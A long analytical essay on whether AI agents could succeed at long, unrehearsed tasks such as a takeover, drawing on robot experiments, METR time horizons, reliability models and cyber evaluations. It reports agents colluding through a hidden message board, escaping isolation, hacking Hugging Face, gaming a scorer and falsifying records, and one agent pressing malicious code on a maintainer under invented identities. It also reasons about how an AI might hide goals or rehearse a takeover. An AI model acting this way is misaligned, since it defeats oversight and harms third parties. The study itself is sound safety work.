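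Choosing the wrong object accounted for only 0.2% of Astra's failed actions. Usually when it failed, it reached for the right object but closed the gripper slightly too high or too far to one side. It could often correct a missed grasp by trying again, but it recovered from only about a third of its failures to line things up precisely. Sometimes it didn't detect that it had dropped an object and continued the lifting or carrying motion without it.

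These figures depend on Astra's judgement of its own work. Du and colleagues compared Astra's judgements with human labels for 400 actions, and the two agreed about the outcome 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% after the labellers reviewed the disagreements and accepted many of Astra's answers. So the figures are approximate, but only a large error would change the conclusion that self-correction is a big part of Astra's success.

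Self-correction also has limits on real hardware. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six RoboDojo tasks with real robot arms, allowing 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, but these scores include credit for partial progress, and few attempts completed the task. When a strong model did badly, the cause was usually an error it couldn't undo. One knocked an object off the table, another bumped a safe shut before everything was inside, and another squeezed the lid of a pen so that it shot out of reach.

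The best example of in-episode learning in these trials came from a bowl-stacking task. A bowl's wall is so thin that the gripper's sensor gives the same reading whether the gripper is holding a bowl or nothing. The stronger models solved this by lifting the gripper slightly to see whether the bowl came up too. The weaker models misread the sensor and kept letting go of bowls they were already holding. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, while none of the four weaker models did so in more than 25%.

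A slight lift is an easy and reliable check. Such checks are less common in the physical world than in mathematics or software, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that write programs for robots and other machines. Testing such a program takes robot time or a good simulator, and the result may be wrong. Of thirteen AI judges tested on whether a robot had succeeded, the best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. In about a quarter of OpenRUA's failed attempts, the instruction omitted a condition for success or conflicted with one.

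Results in the field vary widely with how much an agent can find out about its own failures. ASPIRE, one system in the review, went from 14% to 62% with the same model when it got a detailed record of what its programs had done, a way to rerun repaired versions and a library of earlier fixes.

### How much practice adds

ASPIRE combined a library of stored practice with better feedback. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of practice alone. In their system, Astra attempts a simulated robot task, reviews what happened and writes notes for next time. The notes are limited to 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words. After at most 15 practice attempts at a task, the researchers freeze the notes and test Astra on scenes it hadn't seen in practice. The weights stay the same throughout.

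These runs are practice, because Astra attempts close copies of the task and learns from the outcomes. On twelve RoboDojo tasks in their standard setting, the system with notes succeeded 52.00% of the time, compared with 32.67% for Astra zero-shot.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice. The zero-shot figure comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which Astra used different controls and a lower reasoning effort. The system with notes also had a demonstration of each of the twelve tasks. Such differences can matter more than practice. In the original zero-shot experiment, Astra failed all 50 attempts at the tic-tac-toe task. With the new controls, higher effort and a demonstration, it succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts before it had any notes.

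Yao and colleagues therefore also ran matched comparisons, in which Astra had the same controls, effort, demonstrations and test scenes, and only the notes differed. EBench, in the last row, is another set of simulated robot tasks.

| Comparison | Without practice notes | With practice notes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 RoboDojo tasks, unmatched | 32.67% | 52.00% |
| The same 12 tasks, matched | 10 of 36 attempts (28%) | 19 of 36 attempts (53%) |
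| All 42 RoboDojo tasks, matched | 40.83% | 66.11% |
| 19 EBench tasks, matched | 67.4% | 85.3% |

In the matched comparisons, practice raised Astra's success rate by about 18 to 25 percentage points, which is a large gain. But Astra without practice still succeeded between half and four-fifths as often as Astra with it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI is helpless at a task until it has practiced.

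Tasks that require precision come closer to fitting that idea. On four EBench tasks, including putting a peg in a hole and tightening a nut, success rose from 11.3% to 82.5% with practice. However, the objects were in the same places during practice and testing. Across all the EBench tasks with fixed layouts, about two-thirds of Astra's movements ended within a centimetre of a position recorded in its notes, so it was largely repeating a routine it had already worked out. An AI planning a takeover could not expect conditions to stay the same between practice and the real attempt.

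When the layout was new, Astra reused far fewer positions and relied more on general lessons. For example, it noted that a peg can look lined up with a hole from one camera when the peg is still centimetres above the hole. Such lessons are closer than reused positions to the experience an AI could gain from ordinary work.

Astra also needed very little practice, taking 9 to 15 attempts on each of the precise tasks, whereas AlphaZero played millions of games. The premise that deep learning needs many tries to become reliable at a task looks wrong for a model that has already learned a great deal elsewhere. Nobody gets even ten tries at seizing power, but that is a weaker claim than the original premise.

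Astra could learn without anyone telling it whether it had succeeded. In a separate experiment on eight tasks, its success rate over a series of attempts was 73.8% when it received the official result each time and 65.0% when it had to judge the result itself. An AI that practised part of a plan under an innocent pretext might likewise learn a lot from watching what happened.

An AI can even benefit from another system's practice. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google, read Astra's notes, its success rate on a set of EBench scenes rose from 23.8% to 53.8%. This supports the suggestion that a failed takeover attempt by one AI would leave useful lessons for the next. But the notes left out some of Astra's know-how. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often failed to squeeze the objects it was lifting, an error that the notes never mentioned because Astra rarely made it. Sceptics doubt that an AI could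 get this sort of unwritten know-how from documents.

### How new the tasks are

In the robot experiments, "zero-shot" means that the researchers didn't train the model on the task, but the developer may have done so earlier. LIBERO, the basis for one of OpenRUA's tests, has been public since 2023, so the model's training data may have included material from it. The robot software that OpenRUA's agent used also has many years of public documentation and example code.

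Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was trained in robot simulators. The jump from GPT-5.5's 0.88% to Astra's 22.48% could reflect better general reasoning and vision, or a lot of added training data about moving objects in space. Either way, Astra probably hadn't practised with the exact robot, cameras and objects in each test, though it had surely learned what a stack of bowls should look like.

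ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more strictly, because the player can't look up the rules of a game that nobody has described. But the games are tiny. An agent can try each of its few actions in the first minute, and any rule it discovers stays true. Robot tasks have more familiar goals but messier surroundings.

A takeover would be a mixture of the two. The AI would know its goal and would have read a lot of relevant material, but like a player in ARC-AGI-3, it would have to discover how the world responds to something nobody has tried. Success at the games is evidence that agents can make such discoveries quickly when the world follows fixed rules, but people who suspect an AI of hostile plans don't follow such rules.

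### Mistakes that cost little

Nearly all of these tests are forgiving. A player who gets stuck in ARC-AGI-3 can restart the level and lose only points. Yao and colleagues used robot simulators that pause while the model generates its output and put the objects back in place before each new attempt. Even with real robot arms, Leet and colleagues used software that limits how far an arm can move in one action, so a bad command is less likely to break anything.

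Mistakes do more harm when protection is weaker. Astra had beaten all 40 specialised systems in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on real robot arms, but according to Leet and colleagues, Zhang's team stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements and damaged the hardware.

These tests also have no opponent. If Astra drops a bowl, the other bowls don't become harder to pick up. If a failed step could alert an opponent, as in a takeover, the half of Astra's successes that included a failed action would be at risk, and Astra would depend much more on getting each step right the first time.

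An AI could try to plan around this by starting with steps that look harmless and that it can reverse. For example, it might learn how an organisation handles unusual requests by making a few that have an innocent explanation, much like lifting the bowl slightly to see whether it comes up. But this would work only for the parts of the plan that the AI could disguise, and sooner or later it would have to do something it couldn't explain away.

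Most of the robot attempts were also short. Astra's typical EBench attempt without practice notes took 37 minutes. Astra succeeded in 73.2% of the shorter tasks but only 27.3% of the longer ones.

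## Long tasks and the reliability of a single attempt

Seizing power would take much longer than stacking bowls, and small chances of failure add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten stages, all of them have to succeed, and the AI has a 90% chance at each. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

An AI that is good at every stage of a long plan will usually fail at the whole plan. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of fifty stages, and the stages are independent, its chance of completing the plan is about half a percent.

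The picture changes a lot if the AI can repair its mistakes. Suppose it notices and fixes 80% of its failures before they do lasting damage. A stage then ruins the plan only 2% of the time, and the chance of success is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Halving the number of mistakes, without repairing any, would raise the ten-stage plan's chance of success only to 60%. In the robot tests by Du and colleagues, Astra corrected about 58% of its failed actions. At that rate of correction, the plan would work about 65% of the time.

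These calculations assume that the stages are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances at the others. That assumption fails if several stages depend on the same thing. For example, an AI might have a 90% chance of understanding a government correctly, in which case every stage works, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding it, in which case every stage fails. The whole plan then has a 90% chance of success, the same as each stage.

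The assumption also fails if one mistake makes later ones more likely, which lowers the AI's chance of success. If the AI can still repair 80% of its failures, but half of those it repairs have already alerted someone who then stops the plan, its chance of success falls from 82% to 54%. A takeover would probably involve both kinds of dependence, and nobody knows which would matter more.

### Whether long tasks need long training

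In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning roughly one that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. According to Cotra, the answer depends largely on the "effective horizon length" of the training problem, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback on whether it did well.

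A model that predicts text finds out after every word whether it guessed correctly, so its effective horizon is very short. A model that learned to run companies purely from their eventual success might have to wait years for each result. Cotra's formula is

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the computation the model uses in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much information as a person would in a second. *H* is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. *N* is the number of such horizons the model must train on, which increases with the size of the model. Training takes 3,600 times as much computation if *H* rises from a second to an hour, and about 30 million times as much if it rises from a second to a year.

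Cotra thought any value of *H* from one second to several years was plausible, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the forecast. The no-practice objection implicitly relies on *H* being long for a takeover, so that an AI would have to finish many attempts before it learned much.

Cotra gave a serious reason to expect long horizons. A transformative AI would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. That ability evolved over many generations, each lasting months or years, so developers might also need trials lasting months or years to tell which of two models learns better.

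But there are several ways around this. People can judge early steps without waiting for the final outcome, much as parents reward children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it combine many of them. Some skills learned on short problems, such as the rules of addition, also work on long ones. The long-range part of a task may also be simple. A match of Dota, a team battle game, takes about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well with a horizon of only about two minutes. It was much better at fast fighting than at overall strategy, but its fighting was enough to beat people.

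Cotra also estimated the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. With an effective horizon of an hour, the cost came to about $200 million in 2020. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can now learn at least simple games almost that quickly, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how it trained Astra or what that cost.

### How METR measures long tasks

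METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses the similar term "time horizon" to describe the tasks a model can do after training, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a model gets during training. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and times their successful attempts. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

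The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), complains that many people misread the measure and overstate its precision.

METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours, and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are long enough. The shorter estimates seem fairly robust. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January and remeasured 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

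*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is second-hand, and METR itself describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

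Horizons are much shorter when the agent has to be more reliable. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If an AI had only one attempt at something, the 80% or 99% horizon would be more relevant, but METR doesn't publish the 99% horizon. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

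An agent can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores a task, which earns it a passing mark without doing the work. Suppose an agent honestly completes 40% of the longest tasks and cheats successfully on a quarter of the rest. Its apparent success rate is then 55%, which is enough to move its 50% horizon past the length of those tasks. To correct for this, METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has several people review them, and adjusts the scores. The estimates therefore depend partly on how well METR detects cheating, and a more capable agent may be better at hiding it.

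### How new the tasks are

METR keeps some of its tasks private and insists that companies don't store the data when it runs them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper, also introduced 66 new short tasks. Because METR's six runs are independent, an agent can't use one as practice for the next. The results are therefore mostly evidence about first attempts at particular tasks, though agents learn a lot during each attempt.

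But the kinds of task are familiar. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, which AI companies have strong reasons to train their models on. The agents have had a lot of general practice at such work, even if they haven't seen the particular problem. METR has found similar growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels, and expects horizons to vary enormously across economically valuable work.

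This growth is some evidence that a model can learn long tasks from short ones, but companies rarely say how long their training tasks are. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that it avoids "ultra-long-horizon" tasks in reinforcement learning, yet the model was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long "ultra-long" is. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also points out that companies have increased the computation they use faster than Cotra expected, which may account for some of the progress.

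### From even odds to near certainty

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate an agent's reliability at other lengths. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*p* = 2^(−*t* / *T*₅₀),

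where *T*₅₀ is its 50% horizon. This is how radioactive atoms decay, and Ord likewise calls *T*₅₀ the agent's half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task always squares the chance of success.

With a *T*₅₀ of 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of less than a minute and a half. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failure at any step can ruin the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. The calculation is the same as for the ten-stage plan without repairs, but with the task divided into arbitrarily small stages.

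People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict less than 0.5% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. One possible explanation is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another, which Ord pointed out, is that the data mixed people of different abilities.

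He later changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In an analysis of METR's data, Gus Hamilton had used a more flexible formula, which we can write as

*p* = 2^(−(*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. The agent becomes less likely to fail in each successive minute if *k* is below 1, and more likely if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

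This greatly affects any forecast about very long tasks. In the table, only *k* varies, and the 50% horizon stays at 16 hours. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person.

| Value of *k* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance at a 1,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | less than one in a quintillion |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | about 1 in 4,000 |
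| 0.37 (people) | 45 minutes | less than a second | about 4% |

Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes falls between the first two rows, though its 50% horizon is too uncertain for a precise comparison.

The values at the extremes of the table extrapolate far beyond the data. Less than a second is too short for a meaningful task, and nobody has tested agents on enough thousand-hour projects to check the last column. Ord notes that Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". People who quote a 50% horizon to show that an AI could manage a year-long plot, or that it never could, are relying mostly on their choice of curve.

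### Hard tasks and bad luck

It is also hard to infer how failures build up during a task, because METR compares different tasks of different lengths. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. An agent will complete 70% of one-hour tasks on average. It will complete 53% of two-hour tasks, rather than the 49% expected from a constant 30% chance of failure per hour, because most of the successes come from the easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall in the second hour, even though it is constant within each task.

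*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from a curve of this kind whether the failure rate falls, stays the same or rises during a task, because the *k* of 0.6 might come entirely from differences between tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Running an agent on the same task several times helps separate hard tasks from bad luck. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. So at its 50% horizon, an agent may almost always succeed at many tasks and almost always fail at many others. Astra's results on the Erdős problems were an extreme case of this pattern, since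 it solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others.

Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate how failures build up within a task. Two successful runs of a ten-hour task include twenty hours in which something could have failed. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of two successes on ten-hour tasks should equal the chance of one success on a twenty-hour task. If the failure rate rises during a task, success on a twenty-hour task is less likely than two successes on ten-hour tasks, because the longer task includes later hours when failure is more likely. Two successes at ten hours would then be as likely as one success on a task somewhat shorter than twenty hours.

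The data somewhat favour a failure rate that rises during a task. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the agent's ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's own analysis of METR's older data, the five leading models all showed signs of a rising failure rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

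This doesn't prove that agents get worse as they go. Runs may agree because they share the same computers or software faults, although Zhao tried to exclude this by comparing runs from different batches. The time a task takes a person may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for an AI. Zhao also assumes that a ten-hour task is like the first ten hours of a longer one. To check that, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

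If Zhao is right, though, both sides of the argument over practice need to adjust. An agent would be more reliable than Ord's formula implies on tasks well within its ability, but its success rate would fall more steeply on tasks beyond it. If an agent has an even chance of completing a 100-hour task, a constant failure rate would give it a 99% chance of success only on tasks of the same kind that take up to about an hour and a half. If *k* were 2, that limit would be about twelve hours. An AI with only one chance should therefore choose a plan that is easy for it, but it would have to know which plans are easy.

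### Work that is easy to check

The odds in the table would improve quickly if horizons kept growing. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, then in roughly two years an agent would have an 80% chance of completing a thousand-hour task, whether *k* is 1 or 0.6. But this assumes that progress on METR's tasks carries over to whatever the longer task involves.

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Ord notes that they also involve no interaction with other agents and that running out of resources is rarely a problem. Long projects can share some of these advantages. When an agent ports a program to another language or system, it can run tests after every change to see what it broke. The port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, offered this kind of constant feedback in July 2026. Such a project may take a person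 months, but it consists of thousands of small attempts that the agent can check and repair, so the 80% repair rate in the earlier example seems plausible.

Research is different because a project can go wrong long before anyone notices. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. Still, the agents evidently had the component skills for running experiments, and these weren't enough to produce research those authors accepted.

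METR found something similar when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because the answers can't be checked automatically.

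The gap may also be growing. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete there 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. This is a fair criticism, though real work at a company also depends on background knowledge that any outsider, human or AI, would lack.

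Some parts of a takeover, such as breaking into a computer, would be easy to check, but deciding which officials to deceive or when to stop hiding looks much more like choosing a research direction, which is hard to check. A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how reliably an AI would make those decisions.

### Keeping a secret through every test

Anthropic used a version of the reliability argument when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether the model might have harmful goals and tamper with the work of the organisations that use it. Anthropic's tests found no such goals, so it also had to ask whether the model could have hidden them.

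Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model was hiding a goal, partly because the model made careless mistakes. It miscalculated dates, ignored tools it could have used and accidentally deleted files, often in programming work, for which Anthropic had trained it heavily. To hide a goal, it would have had to avoid revealing it in many tests and monitored conversations. Anthropic saw no plausible way for the model to become that reliable without extensive training specifically in hiding a goal, and no such training had taken place.

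Hiding is a long task with almost no chance to repair a mistake. If a model had a 99.9% chance of keeping its secret in each of 1,000 independent tests, it would keep the secret in all of them only 37% of the time. In one exercise, testers told Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't consider that strong evidence, because there was no human result for comparison and nobody had fine-tuned the model to do well.

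The argument is weakest where it infers that a model that makes careless mistakes would also be careless about hiding its goals. Somebody who constantly gets dates wrong may never let slip an affair. Hiding goals may also take less skill than acting on them. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide not to act on its goals at all, or to act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months, but it doubts that a model would reach this point without earlier failures that gave a warning.

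The claim that such reliability requires training aimed at it also resembles the no-practice objection's premise about deep learning. The training experiments partly support this claim, since practising a particular combination helps a great deal. But models also got better at combinations they had never practised, so a model might get better at hiding by training on other work that penalises small mistakes. Anthropic limited the argument to a model "at the observed level of capabilities", and the argument weakens as models become more reliable.

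METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

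## Unrehearsed cyber operations in tests and in real incidents

Hacking should be one of the parts of a takeover that current AI agents do best, because it is easy to check whether a break-in has worked. Researchers have tested agents' hacking on simulated networks, and in July 2026 agents attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The steps require skills as different as surveying a network and working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

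Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

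AISI also uses narrower exercises, which test skills such as reverse engineering in isolation. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these every time, though each would take an expert more than eight hours. So, as in the training experiments, combining the skills was still harder than using them separately, but the gap was much smaller than for Yuan's model that had practised only single functions.

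The network had no security staff or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The model started with access to the network. Within one attempt it could make any number of mistakes and try again, much as Astra could with its mathematical proofs. Models got further when AISI let them work for longer. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

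AISI doesn't say how much the models had trained on similar work. It built the network itself, so the exact layout was probably new to the models, but security exercises with published solutions are common on the internet, so this kind of work was probably familiar. The result is good evidence that a model can combine well-practised skills into a long attack without rehearsing that attack, but weak evidence about skills that nobody trains.

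### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. Their instructions allowed them to use only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

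OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR and Redwood Research. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published no count of its own but called METR's figure accurate, the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

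The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They went from controlling part of one server to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also found previously unknown software flaws, so they can't have been following published instructions for every step.

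The agents also organised themselves. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], took over the notes of an earlier agent that had less of its budget left and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others specialised in particular parts of the attack, or used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop agents from interfering with each other. The coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time, but found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

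Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances at the test so that the others could learn from the result. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In the no-practice objection, a single AI gets a single try. But an AI that runs as many copies can let some of them fail at a step while the rest learn from the failures, as long as failing doesn't expose the others.

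### What the agents were after

Nothing suggests that the agents wanted power over anyone. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use couldn't produce a working attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

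The agents therefore looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit the answers, because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They spent days on an elaborate deception to get past this check, but OpenAI hadn't included it, so the answers alone would have earned a perfect score.

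The agents' mistake was understandable. A commenter under the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out that the public version of the test does penalise answers found in an unintended way. The agents had read the documentation correctly, but OpenAI's copy of the test was different. A practice run with a visible score would have corrected the mistake, but agents stopped running once they submitted, so none could report its score.

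This is some of the better evidence for the no-practice objection. The agents were very good at the individual steps, but their plan rested on a false belief that none of their reading could correct. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", but METR found that the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. METR adds that they might have found one later, since many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons it couldn't establish.

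### How people found out

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI didn't yet know that the attackers were its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack only because agents were by then also breaking into its own systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there. The next day, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

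OpenAI took more than a week to trace the large, noisy attack to the agents, even though they had made little effort to hide from people. They did try to falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. An AI trying to stay hidden might have had longer before it was traced, but it would also have had to give up much of the noisy exploration that made the attack work.

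The victim discovered the attack and announced it before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. That is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off the power of the companies' models, which some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Whether the attack was rehearsed

As far as anyone knows, no agent had broken into Hugging Face's servers before July. But the agents that broke in that month had practised much of what they did there, and OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some of it.

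The earliest signs came in May, during training, when an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had used this improvised message board to get onto the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Some also found and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service.

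OpenAI later reviewed the training records of the research model behind most of the attack. In one task, the model had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the site had no way to do this. The model took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run, and that agents shared more serious information through unauthorised channels. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed.

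These episodes were more like the junctions between skills in Kong and colleagues' theory than practice runs, because none came close enough to the whole attack. By July, the sequence of getting around a restriction, finding other agents and sharing findings was familiar, even if the target was new. The attack is therefore a less clear counterexample to the strong version of the objection than it first appears.

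The incident is a much clearer counterexample to the premise that people would notice the rehearsals and stop them. A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the internal service down, and OpenAI then found the break-in, erased the message board and fixed the flaw. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days, through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. The rehearsals continued because they looked like ordinary trouble with a test, and because the people responding didn't understand what the messages meant.

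### The maintainer who said no

AISI had an incident of its own two weeks later. To compare two simulated networks, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took on the real internet, outside the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, a later model from Anthropic, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in 1 of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

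That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

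The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when a general monitoring system flagged data leaving through a network that people use to hide where their traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

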